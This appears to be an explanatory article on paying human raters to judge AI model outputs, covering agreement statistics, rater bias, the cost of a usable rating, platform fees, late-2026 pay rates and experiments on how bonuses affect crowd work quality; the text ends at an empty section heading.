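# Paying People to Judge AI Model Outputs: Cost, Reliability and the Choice Between Crowd and Expert Raters

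## How people judge model outputs and how their reliability is measured

In human evaluation, people called raters judge what an AI model produces, such as an answer to a question, a summary or a refusal. Developers use the results to choose between versions of a model or to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and researchers use them to compare systems. Each item a rater judges is either a single output or a pair of outputs to the same prompt, and a rating is one rater's judgment of one item. The requester is the person or organisation that designs the task and pays for it.

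Software can also score text at far lower cost. But in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) found that automatic scores often match human judgments poorly, and concluded that human evaluation remains essential. Many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a large language model that replaces a human rater. Researchers usually check these judges against human ratings, so errors in those ratings also affect the check.

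### From prompts to a decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model, B, is better than its current model, A. It picks 100 prompts that resemble what users ask, and both models answer all of them. Each prompt and its two answers form one item, so there are 100 items, the median size of a human evaluation in one survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite. Several raters judge each item. Each rater reads the prompt and the two answers, in shuffled order and without the models' names, and picks the better answer. The company then either takes a majority vote on each item or counts all the ratings together. If 60% of the ratings favour B, the preference margin δ (the distance of that share from one half) is 0.10. The company must then decide whether a margin of that size could be luck and whether it justifies switching to B.

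*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models obey the rules of behaviour that their developers publish. For the human part of the study, the researchers sampled rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, chose one test prompt per rule, and collected 60 answers from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three raters from the platform Prolific, paid about $14 an hour, marked each answer as compliant or not. LLM judges had done most of the audit, and the researchers used the human ratings to check whether those judges could stand in for people.

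In a third arrangement, raters label the raw material without seeing any model's output. For instance, they mark social media comments as toxic or harmless, and the requester scores both models against those labels. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluations of this kind. Much of the older evidence on raters also comes from labelling, and it applies only partly to judging model outputs.

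### Who rates, and in what format

Requesters find raters in three main places. The cheapest is usually an open crowd platform, where anyone who meets the entry conditions can take small tasks. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes the process on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The requester posts a batch of short forms, sets the payment per form and the number of different accounts that must complete each one, and can restrict the work to people who have passed a small test. Afterwards the requester approves the work and may add a bonus. Such platforms remain in wide use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text responses from crowds. Of those 100, 58 had collected responses to evaluate model outputs, 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used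 MTurk.

Managed contractors are a second source of raters. A data company or the requester recruits them, trains them on the requester's guidelines and keeps them on the work for weeks or months. The third source is experts, such as translators or physicians, whose professional knowledge is relevant to the item. These categories can overlap. Ahmed and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, an open platform, but used its pool of "AI taskers", whom it markets as specialists in this kind of work.

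The format of the question matters as much as who answers it. Numerical scales, typically from 1 to 5, are the most common format. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of studies used them. They also report the standard complaints that people find the scales unintuitive and agree poorly when they use them, and that most of the usual statistics are inappropriate for the results, since the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Raters can avoid this problem by choosing the better of two answers, but these choices don't show how good either answer is, and a model can win most of its comparisons with answers that nobody should rely on. Yes/no criteria, as in *SpecEval*, suit questions about rules and safety. In the most laborious format, raters mark every error in a text. One such protocol took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per 300-word text, though raters agreed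 well and caught kinds of error that automatic scores had missed.

None of these formats helps much if raters don't know what they are supposed to judge. Gehrmann and colleagues discuss a review of 165 papers, which found that more than half of the 478 evaluation questions had no definition of the quality being judged, and that the papers used the word "fluency" for 15 different criteria.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

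When there is no answer key, the usual test of ratings is whether different raters give the same answer to the same item. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters match. With more raters, it is the share of pairs of raters who match.

Raw agreement is a flawed measure of reliability because two raters would agree on some items even if they never read them. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

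Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The denominator is the most that raters could improve on chance agreement, and the numerator is how much they did improve on it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Pe is estimated from how often each rater picks each model. If both raters pick model A half the time and model B the other half, they will both pick A by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both pick B on another 0.25, so Pe is 0.50.

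Let two raters judge the 100 comparisons above and match on 80 of them. The table shows two ways in which this can happen.

| | Each picks A half the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 items | 70 items |
| Both pick B | 40 items | 10 items |
| They differ | 20 items | 20 items |
| Raw agreement, Po | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, Pe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.375 |

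In the second column, Pe is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Kappa drops because the raters in this column are much worse at agreeing on where B wins, though people often treat the drop as a quirk of the formula. When one rater picks B, the other agrees on 40 items out of 50 in the first column, but only 10 out of 20 in the second. Raw agreement doesn't show this difference because B wins so rarely in the second column. If "B" stood for "unsafe", the requester would care about agreement on B in particular.

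Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead: α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two columns it comes to 0.60 and 0.38, almost the same as kappa. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, alpha accepts any number of raters, any type of scale and missing ratings. This makes it more useful than kappa for untidy data such as crowd ratings, where hardly anyone rates every item. It can also weigh disagreements by their size, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5.

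Some researchers replace kappa with a prevalence-adjusted version (PABAK) when one label dominates. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give in India, reported PABAK for human checks of translations, nearly all of which were acceptable. PABAK equals (kPo − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of answer options. It is 0.60 in both columns of the table. With two options, the formula becomes 2Po − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. Artstein and Poesio discuss the same quantity under the name S, and object that a designer can raise it by adding options that nobody uses. In the example, adding a "tie" button that no rater pressed would raise it from 0.60 to 0.70.

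It seems better to publish raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the share of each label together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation. The measures can differ widely. In *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy harms in the skills of AI agents, three raters agreed 83.4% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.478 and an alpha of 0.380. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), domain experts who checked a language model's annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because almost every annotation was correct. Modest values are also normal when the question is hard. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters judged each response with an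 average kappa of 0.33, and all five gave the same answer on about a quarter of the items.

### A kappa near zero

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues calculated kappa for each pair of their three human raters and got 0.226, −0.023 and 0.014. They attribute the low values to one dominant label, since most of the 60 answers were compliant.

A dominant label is a plausible reason for the low kappas, because it lowers the kappa that goes with any given raw agreement. But it can't be the whole explanation. However lopsided the labels are, a kappa of zero means the two raters matched about as often as they would have by answering at random in the same proportions. The study's appendix on human raters doesn't include raw agreement, so readers can't tell whether these pairs matched on 90% of answers or on 65%.

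The small sample may matter just as much. Suppose two raters each mark 6 of the 60 answers as non-compliant. If they mark none of the same answers, kappa is −0.11. With one answer in common it is 0.07, and with two it is 0.26. All three *SpecEval* values fall within that range, so under this assumption a couple of answers could account for the whole spread. Sixty answers with few violations provide very little evidence about whether people can agree on what a violation is.

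Ahmed and colleagues therefore looked at relative values, and found that each rater agreed with the LLM judges at least as well as with the other people. The first rater's average kappa was 0.249 with the LLM judges and 0.102 with the other people, and the second rater's averages were 0.173 and 0.120. The third rater's agreement with both groups was close to chance (0.001 and −0.004). This person may have been careless or may have read the rules differently from everyone else, and kappa can't show which. When agreement between people is close to chance, an LLM judge can easily match it.

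### Agreement without validity

Ratings are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat agreement between raters as necessary but not sufficient for validity, because two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

*SpecEval* contains an example, although its judges are language models. Under one OpenAI rule, models were supposed to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. One test prompt was a request for resuscitation instructions for a friend lying unconscious beside a pool, with an ambulance on the way. All three models gave the instructions, and all three LLM judges agreed that every answer was non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording against its purpose, so models that tried to save a life scored badly on preventing harm.

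Human raters also share biases. One study reviewed by Gehrmann and colleagues found that MTurk raters tended to judge a text by its form rather than its content. In another, ratings of how informative a summary was rose with its length. Raters can therefore consistently prefer a wrong answer because it is long and fluent. Chatbots are a newer source of false agreement. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience had noticed text from language models in their data. Those were writing tasks, but a rater asked to pick the better of two answers can just as easily paste both into a chatbot. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, but their agreement won't be evidence of human preferences.

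Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, since people differ in what they want from a text. When several people picked the most important sentences in news articles for a summary, a majority agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article on average.

### Which errors average out

A rating can be thought of as the sum of three parts: the quality of the item, a bias that all raters share, and an error specific to that rater on that occasion. The third part includes misreadings, slips and arbitrary choices between nearly equal answers. If these errors are independent, they tend to cancel when ratings are combined. For example, if raters each independently pick the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right on 89.6% of items and a majority of five on 94.2%.

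Adding raters does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose every rater prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is the worse one on 15 of the 100 items. Fifty raters will get those 15 items wrong just as five would, and the extra ratings will only make the requester more confident in the mistake. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that averaging over more people reduces bias only if they are representative of the people whose judgment the requester wants. Recruiting more raters from the same narrow pool doesn't make the group more representative.

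Differences in strictness fall between the two. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five raters applied one rubric to the same 30 outputs, and the number they marked "Below Target" on one criterion ranged from 1 to 13. This is a stable difference in how people read the rubric, so collecting more ratings from the same person will not remove it. It does relatively little harm when every rater judges both models, because a strict rater marks both down. But if a strict rater sees mostly model B's answers, B will look worse than it is. Alpha cannot reveal this problem because it does not separate systematic differences from random error.

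The common practice of collecting three to five labels per item relies on errors that cancel out when labels are combined. Pandita and colleagues trace it to Snow and colleagues, who studied the labelling of language data, much of it for training software. Snow and colleagues gave five labelling tasks to MTurk workers, with ten labels per item, and paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels. The well-known figure of four labels per item comes from one task, in which people scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. On average, it took the mean of four crowd labels to correlate with the experts' scores about as well as a single expert's did, but the number varied by emotion. Two labels were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten crowd labels fell short of one expert.

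Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to recognise emotions from these headlines. It usually did better when trained on one set of crowd labels than on one expert's labels, perhaps because each crowd set came from several people whose individual biases partly offset each other. On two other tasks, they used items with known answers to estimate each worker's error pattern and weighted the votes accordingly, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points on one task and three on the other. The method assumes that workers err independently given the true answer, and it needs true answers for calibration, which the expert scores for the headlines came close enough to providing. Nobody in the study judged a model's output or chose between two systems.

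## What one usable rating costs

Snow and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per label in 2008 for quick decisions about short texts, but comparing two long chatbot answers takes minutes. Besides the rater's pay for that time, the requester pays platform fees, pays for work that it later discards, and pays people to learn the task. Budgets therefore need to use the cost of a usable rating, meaning one that passes the quality checks and enters the analysis.

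### The cost formula

C = w × t × (1 + f) / [(1 − d) × (1 − g)] + S / n

Here w is the hourly pay, t is the time per rating in hours, and f is the platform's fee as a share of pay. The letter d is the share of ratings that the requester pays for and then discards, and g is the share of the work made up of gold items, which have known answers and which the requester mixes in to measure each rater's accuracy. S is the cost of screening and training one rater, and n is the number of usable ratings that rater then delivers.

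Suppose raters earn $15 an hour and need 6 minutes per comparison, or $1.50 in pay per rating. A 40% fee brings this to $2.10. If 10% of the work is gold items and the requester discards 10% of the rest, then of every 100 paid ratings, 90 are on real items and 81 are usable. Each usable rating then costs $2.10 / 0.81 = $2.59. Screening and training at $40 per rater, spread over 100 usable ratings, add $0.40. The total is $2.99, about twice the pay. A company that wants five usable ratings on each of 100 comparisons would need about $1,500.

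Losses from discards and gold items compound, so with 30% discards and 20% gold items, the requester has to buy 1 / (0.7 × 0.8) = 1.79 ratings for every usable one, rather than the 1.5 you would get by adding the two percentages to 1.

Screening costs depend heavily on how many candidates fail. In an invented example, a qualification test (one that raters must pass before they get real work) costs $5 per candidate and one candidate in four passes, so each accepted rater costs $20. An hour of paid training at $15, plus the 40% fee, adds $21, which brings the total to $41 per accepted rater.

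Only discarded work that the requester paid for belongs in d. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, requesters pay nothing for people who give up or run out of time. People who fail a requester's own screening questions receive a small payment, which belongs in S.

It is easy to underestimate how long a rating takes, and the contract determines who loses money as a result. A requester who offers $1 for a task they expect to take 4 minutes intends to pay $15 an hour. If the task takes 8 minutes, the requester still pays $1 per rating, but the rater earns only $7.50 an hour. That is below Prolific's $8 minimum, and Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people actually took, not the requester's estimate. On an hourly contract, the same mistake doubles the requester's bill.

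### Platform fees and minimum pay

Prolific charges companies a fee of 42.857% on top of what participants earn, so participants get $70 of every $100 a company spends. Universities and non-profits pay 33.3%. The fee also applies to bonuses. Value-added tax, where due, applies only to the fee, so a 20% tax would raise the company's total from $100 to $106. Filtering participants by characteristics the platform already has on file costs nothing extra.

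Prolific requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. A smaller platform has the same required minimum but recommends $10, according to MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*.

MTurk, where Snow and colleagues bought their labels, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, and Amazon's own labelling services lost access to its workers the same day (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*, 2026). Its final fees, which Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* still lists, help in reading older studies. Amazon charged requesters 20% on top of pay and bonuses, with a minimum of one cent per assignment, so the fee on a one-cent task was 100%. For tasks with ten or more assignments, it charged a further 20% on pay. Nine ratings of a $1 task therefore cost $10.80 and ten cost $14.00, which gave requesters a financial reason to stop at nine.

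Prices for managed work are harder to find. Prolific offers to recruit experts and check their work, but prices each project individually (*Get expert human feedback, fast*). Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that contractors at Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, receive 60–70% of the company's gross revenue. This implies a markup of 43–67% on their pay. The low end matches what Prolific charges companies, but Mercor's share also has to cover recruitment and project management. At that markup, a requester would pay between $129 and $150 an hour for an expert who earns $90.

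### What raters earned in late 2026

Most current figures are advertised rates for "AI training" work in general, which includes writing prompts and model answers as well as judging outputs. On December 5, 2026, the front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), listed a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms. One of the site's closest listings to ordinary rating work was for a "Prompt & Response Evaluator" at the company micro1, at $40 to $70 an hour.

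*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, AITraining.jobs, compares platforms over the four weeks to December 4. For each of four fields, the table gives the median advertised hourly rate on the highest- and lowest-paying platforms.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
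| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Advertised pay seems to depend more on the platform than on the field. The highest medians in these four fields differ by a factor of 1.6, but within each field the best-paying platform advertises 3.7 to 10 times as much as the worst-paying one. Location explains part of this difference. Across law, medicine and finance, the widest gap is between $12 and $300 when all countries are included, and between $24 and $300 among jobs open to US residents. Even among those US jobs, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For testing models for harmful behaviour, the US median is $90, and platform medians range from $50 to $150. Differences in the work probably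 explain some of the remaining spread, since a broad label like "medicine" can cover both specialist surgeons and nursing students.

Headline rates are higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. These offers are for scarce specialists, so they are a poor guide to what a requester would pay a typical physician or programmer.

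Figures for actual pay are scarcer and mostly lower. Mercor gives an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. This is the company's own number, but it refers to signed contracts. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Its respondents are closer to managed contractors than to hired specialists, and a union has an interest in documenting low pay. On open platforms, the $14 an hour that Ahmed and colleagues paid is somewhat above Prolific's recommended minimum.

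Unpaid time lowers these wages further. In the survey by CWA, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week. Someone who earns $15 for each of those hours and waits another eight unpaid makes $11.76 an hour. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a browser plugin to log the activity of 100 MTurk workers for a week. They completed 40,903 tasks and spent 33% of their time on unpaid work.

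None of this appears on the requester's bill, but a requester who chooses to pay for it can add it to the formula. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who evaluated chatbot answers for $15 an hour. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour. Paying him for the training would have cost $180. At 6 minutes per rating, his 36 hours would yield 360 ratings, so paying for the training would add $0.50 to the cost of each, before fees and losses.

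### What real campaigns have paid

For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) spent more than $30,000 on MTurk to evaluate 2,025 summaries written by nine language models. That is about $15 per summary, five times the price of a rating in the worked example, but each summary required many separate judgments. Raters checked 8,133 summary sentences for factual errors and judged whether 2,673 candidate key facts were correct and important. They then judged whether the sentence contained the fact in each of 101,013 sentence-fact pairs. Three raters checked each sentence for errors and three judged each key fact. If three also judged every pair, the total was about 335,000 judgments, or 166 per summary, and each judgment cost roughly nine cents.

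The terms of the formula appear in Lee and colleagues' costs. They paid 50% above the US minimum wage, or about $10.90 an hour if they meant the federal minimum of $7.25. A bonus of $25 for every 500 consecutive good tasks added at most five cents per task. Raters had to answer all ten questions on a test correctly before they could start. Tasks with predetermined answers made up 20% of the work, so Lee and colleagues bought five tasks for every four real ones, which alone raised the cost of each real task by 25%.

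Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the reading time. Some source texts ran to more than 10,000 words, so the rating page highlighted the sentences most similar to the claim being checked. For factual errors, it also showed a language model's verdict and reasoning. Raters could then finish quickly by accepting the model's verdict, which made many of the control tasks necessary.

Better-qualified raters cost more per hour. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors $35 an hour to rate search results rather than generated text. Each contractor had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they rated. In each of 933 reviews, a contractor graded the documents that two competing ranking systems had placed in their top five. This produced 7,080 grades, between seven and eight per review, each based on four questions. Every ten minutes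 spent per review would have added about $5,400 to the total pay.

Quality control in that study took up little of the raters' time. Some reviews contained one off-topic document, and grading it above zero voided the whole review. The quality team also excluded one contractor, who had completed 14 reviews, about 1.5% of the total. But Schmidt and colleagues had a separate team for recruitment, quality control and all contact with the raters. That team's salaries add to the cost of the ratings, but the $35 hourly rate doesn't include them.

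The industry spends far more than either study did. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That money buys training data as well as evaluations, so the total is little help in estimating the price of a rating. The average is about $133 per contractor per day, which suggests that each person works roughly an hour and a half a day if paid $90 an hour.

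### Short crowd tasks and long expert tasks

The cost of a usable rating is the rater's pay multiplied by factors for fees, discards and gold items, plus a separate amount for screening. Screening therefore makes up a larger share of the cost when tasks are very short. The table compares the worked example with a 30-second crowd task and a 45-minute expert task. In all three, the assumed rates are 40% for fees, 10% for discards and 10% for gold items. Screening costs $40 per crowd rater, spread over 100 usable ratings, and $400 per expert, spread over 40 usable ratings.

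| | Short crowd task | Worked example | Long expert task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and time | $12, 30 seconds | $15, 6 minutes | $90, 45 minutes |
| Pay per rating | $0.10 | $1.50 | $67.50 |
| Platform fee | $0.04 | $0.60 | $27.00 |
| Discards and gold items | $0.03 | $0.49 | $22.17 |
| Screening and training | $0.40 | $0.40 | $10.00 |
| **Cost of a usable rating** | **$0.57** | **$2.99** | **$126.67** |

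In the short task, screening makes up 70% of the cost and pay makes up less than a fifth. At $15 an hour, this screening costs more than everything else combined whenever a rating takes less than about 56 seconds. Doubling the wage would raise the price of a usable rating from $0.57 to $0.75, a modest increase if better pay brings better work. Keeping the same raters for 500 ratings each, about four hours of work, would instead cut the price to $0.25. The alternative is to screen less and rely on the platform's free filters.

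The cost of a usable rating on the expert task depends almost entirely on hourly pay and time. Getting twice as many ratings from each expert would save $5, or 4%. Shortening the task from 45 minutes to 30 would save $39, and finding equally good experts at half the rate would save $58. Given the spread of advertised rates, finding them at half the rate may be possible, though a platform that offers half as much may also attract different people.

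Wasted ratings also cost much more with experts. If the requester discards 20% of ratings instead of 10%, each usable crowd rating costs about two cents more and each usable expert rating costs $14.58 more. Gold items, which are questions with known answers, are expensive for the same reason, since an expert who spends 45 minutes on one charges as much as for a real item. A check inside a real item, such as the off-topic documents that Schmidt and colleagues used, takes only a small part of that time.

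## How pay affects the quality of ratings

Whether higher pay is worth its cost depends on how much it improves the ratings. Experiments disagree on this, partly because some raised the level of pay while others changed the payment scheme. A piece rate pays for each unit of work, a quota pays only for a finished batch, and an accuracy bonus pays extra for work that passes a check. Hassairi notes in *Essays on Labor Supply* that higher pay can raise productivity by attracting better workers (sorting) or by getting the same people to work harder (incentives).

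Most of these experiments took place on MTurk and used tasks with right answers, such as finding typos. They are better evidence of how people respond to money than of how well they judge a chatbot's answer.

### More pay, more work

Mason and Watts ran two MTurk experiments in 2009 whose results many researchers later tried to explain or overturn. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), workers earned a fixed reward for each task and could do as many as they liked. Those offered more per task did more tasks, but their work was no better.

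Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one. When they asked workers afterward what the task should pay, the answers were higher than the actual pay and rose with it. Better-paid workers thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded and had no extra reason to try harder.

Yin and colleagues also point to a simpler reason. If every acceptable task earns the same reward and more tasks are always available, a worker makes more money by doing each one just well enough to be accepted. A higher piece rate doesn't change that, and it increases the earnings a worker gives up for each extra minute of care.

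Mason and Watts found that the payment scheme did matter, as a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Under a quota, workers earn nothing for a half-finished batch. A requester could do this with ratings by paying for a completed set of judgments on each answer instead of for each judgment, though a rater can still click through the whole set without reading.

A raise can pay for itself without improving the quality of ratings if it persuades each rater to do more of them. In the earlier example of a 30-second crowd task, each rater delivered 100 usable ratings at $0.57 each. At double the wage, the cost per rating is the same if each rater stays for about 176 ratings, or an hour and a half of work instead of 50 minutes.

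### Changing the bonus partway through

Yin and colleagues tested whether a larger accuracy bonus gets better work. They gave each worker two tasks in a row, with base pay of one cent per task and a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. In one experiment, workers had three minutes to click a moving target and earned the bonus for more than 400 correct clicks. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each experiment had ten pay conditions, with 100 workers per condition.

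When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size made no significant difference to quality or effort, and workers offered 32 cents did about as well as those offered 4. Changing the bonus between tasks did have a clear effect. Compared with people who got 4 cents both times, those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 more clicks in one experiment and 0.30 more differences in the other. Those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse on the second task than people who got 32 cents both times, by 64 clicks and 0.76 differences. This fits the anchoring account, in which people judge the second bonus against the first.

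The study is a limited guide to setting bonuses. It had no condition without a bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses help. Average scores in the clicking task stayed below 360, so the bonus was probably out of reach for many workers. Yin and colleagues also dropped everyone who couldn't say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, about a fifth of the people they recruited. The results describe workers who noticed the change, and the average effect on a whole crowd may be smaller.

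Still, a requester who pays generously for a pilot and then cuts the rate for the main work is taking a risk. Starting low and raising pay is less certain to help for long, because these workers did their second task minutes after the first, and a rater who stays for weeks may soon treat the higher rate as normal.

### Accuracy bonuses and the fear of rejection

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that both higher pay and accuracy bonuses can improve quality. They offered 1,000 MTurk workers $0.50 to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20 planted typos. After accepting the task, one group was told it would get an extra dollar regardless of performance, another was promised the dollar for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found, and a third was told nothing about a bonus. Both bonus groups found 1.3 more typos on average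 than the third group. The accuracy bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. Average pay was $0.97 with the accuracy bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one, so each additional typo cost about 36 cents in bonuses rather than 77.

The unconditional dollar improved the work, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers still thought their pay depended on quality, because an MTurk requester could reject poor work, leaving the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating. To test this, the researchers told half of each group that finding a single typo would guarantee the base pay. The guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 in the group with the unconditional dollar.

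Ho and colleagues express this as a choice of quality, q, that maximises

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the worker's cost of producing quality q. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker values two more minutes of careful reading time at 20 cents and believes the extra care would raise the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. With base pay of $0.50, the extra care is worth 7.5 cents, so the worker skips it. With base pay of $1.50, it is worth 22.5 cents, slightly more than the time. If the base pay stays at $0.50 but the extra care also makes a $1 bonus 40 percentage points more likely, the care is worth 47.5 cents.

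Once workers in this model are certain to be paid, raising their base pay gives them no reason to do better work. This may explain why earlier studies found no effect. Ho and colleagues point out that previous studies used easy tasks or gave instructions that told people how much work was enough.

Guaranteeing base pay made no significant difference to workers who had an accuracy bonus. A requester can therefore promise everyone the base pay and use the bonus to reward care. The guarantee is fairer to honest workers who misjudge a few items.

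### How large a bonus, and for which tasks

In further proofreading experiments by Ho and colleagues, adding a five-cent bonus to the $0.50 base pay made no difference. With bonuses of up to $1, workers found 1.4 more typos per extra dollar, though most of the gain came before the bonus reached its maximum. Offering the bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found worked about as well as requiring 75%, but requiring 100% didn't significantly improve on no bonus, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers told to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those told to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 typos is also five. Workers seem to aim higher than they need to when they don't know the exact target.

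These results help reconcile the studies. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes on MTurk and found that most made little difference, but their bonus was three cents on a base payment of 30 cents. Yin and colleagues offered bonuses of at least four times the base, and at that level a further increase might not add much.

Two of the schemes in Shaw's comparison did work, each adding almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One cut the pay of workers who disagreed with others. The other, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Comparing raters with each other to set their pay is attractive for model outputs, which often have no answer key, but a simple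 penalty for disagreement gives raters a reason to guess what the majority will say. If most people prefer the longer answer, a rater who spots an error in it loses money by reporting it.

Ho and colleagues also tried accuracy bonuses on other tasks. They suspected that bonuses help only on "effort-responsive" tasks, which people can do better by trying harder. They used time spent as a proxy for effort and checked whether people who took longer did better when no bonus was offered.

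| Task | Workers | What an extra minute went with | Effect of an accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading an article | 1,000 | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Deciding whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers | More correct answers than under any other pay condition |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant gain | No significant gain (95.2% correct without it) |
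| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | 400 | No significant gain | No significant gain (75.4% correct without it) |

The handwriting task left almost no room for improvement. The audio task left plenty, but higher pay didn't help workers make out words they couldn't hear clearly. The evidence covers only four tasks, and the link between time and quality doesn't prove that slowing people down would improve their work, since conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate.

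The image experiment also controlled for sorting. When two offers for the same task appear side by side, most people take the better one, so the requester can't tell whether the money changed workers' behaviour or attracted different workers. Ho and colleagues first paid workers five cents to sign up for notices of future tasks, then randomly assigned 800 of them to four offers, showing each person only one. About equal numbers completed the task under each offer, and those paid a flat $1.50 still did better than those paid $0.50, so the gain came mostly from incentives. This design separates the effect of incentives from sorting, but it doesn't measure how much a requester could gain by attracting better people with a public offer.

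Ho and colleagues found that MTurk workers given an unexpected raise did no better than those told of the same pay in advance. They contrast this with a study on oDesk, a market for longer jobs, in which workers who accepted $3 an hour and then learned they would get $4 did better than workers promised $4 from the start. The oDesk jobs lasted three hours, while the MTurk tasks averaged under nine minutes. The goodwill created by a surprise raise may therefore improve work more among managed contractors than among people who do one short task and leave.

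### Fair pay

In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) proposed that pay improves work when it makes people feel fairly treated. They offered 152 US workers on MTurk either $0.40 or $1.00 for about eight minutes' work (equivalent to $3 or $7.50 an hour). Everyone clicked a moving target for two minutes and took an attention test, in which they were instructed to ignore a question and click the title instead. The workers didn't know during the tasks that Ye and colleagues would later top up everyone's pay to $7.50 an hour.

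The better-paid group was more satisfied and rated the fairness of its pay at 3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the lower-paid group. Ye and colleagues report that perceived fairness linked pay to performance in the clicking task but not in the attention test.

However, the direct link between pay and performance was close to zero in both tasks, with correlations of −0.05 for clicks and −0.06 for the attention test. People with higher pay felt better treated but didn't click more. Workers answered the fairness questions after the work, and the questions asked whether pay reflected their effort and performance, so their performance could have affected their answers. The two offers also ran at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The effect on satisfaction is easier to believe, and it matters to a requester who wants trained raters to come back.

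### Clear rules compared with a bonus
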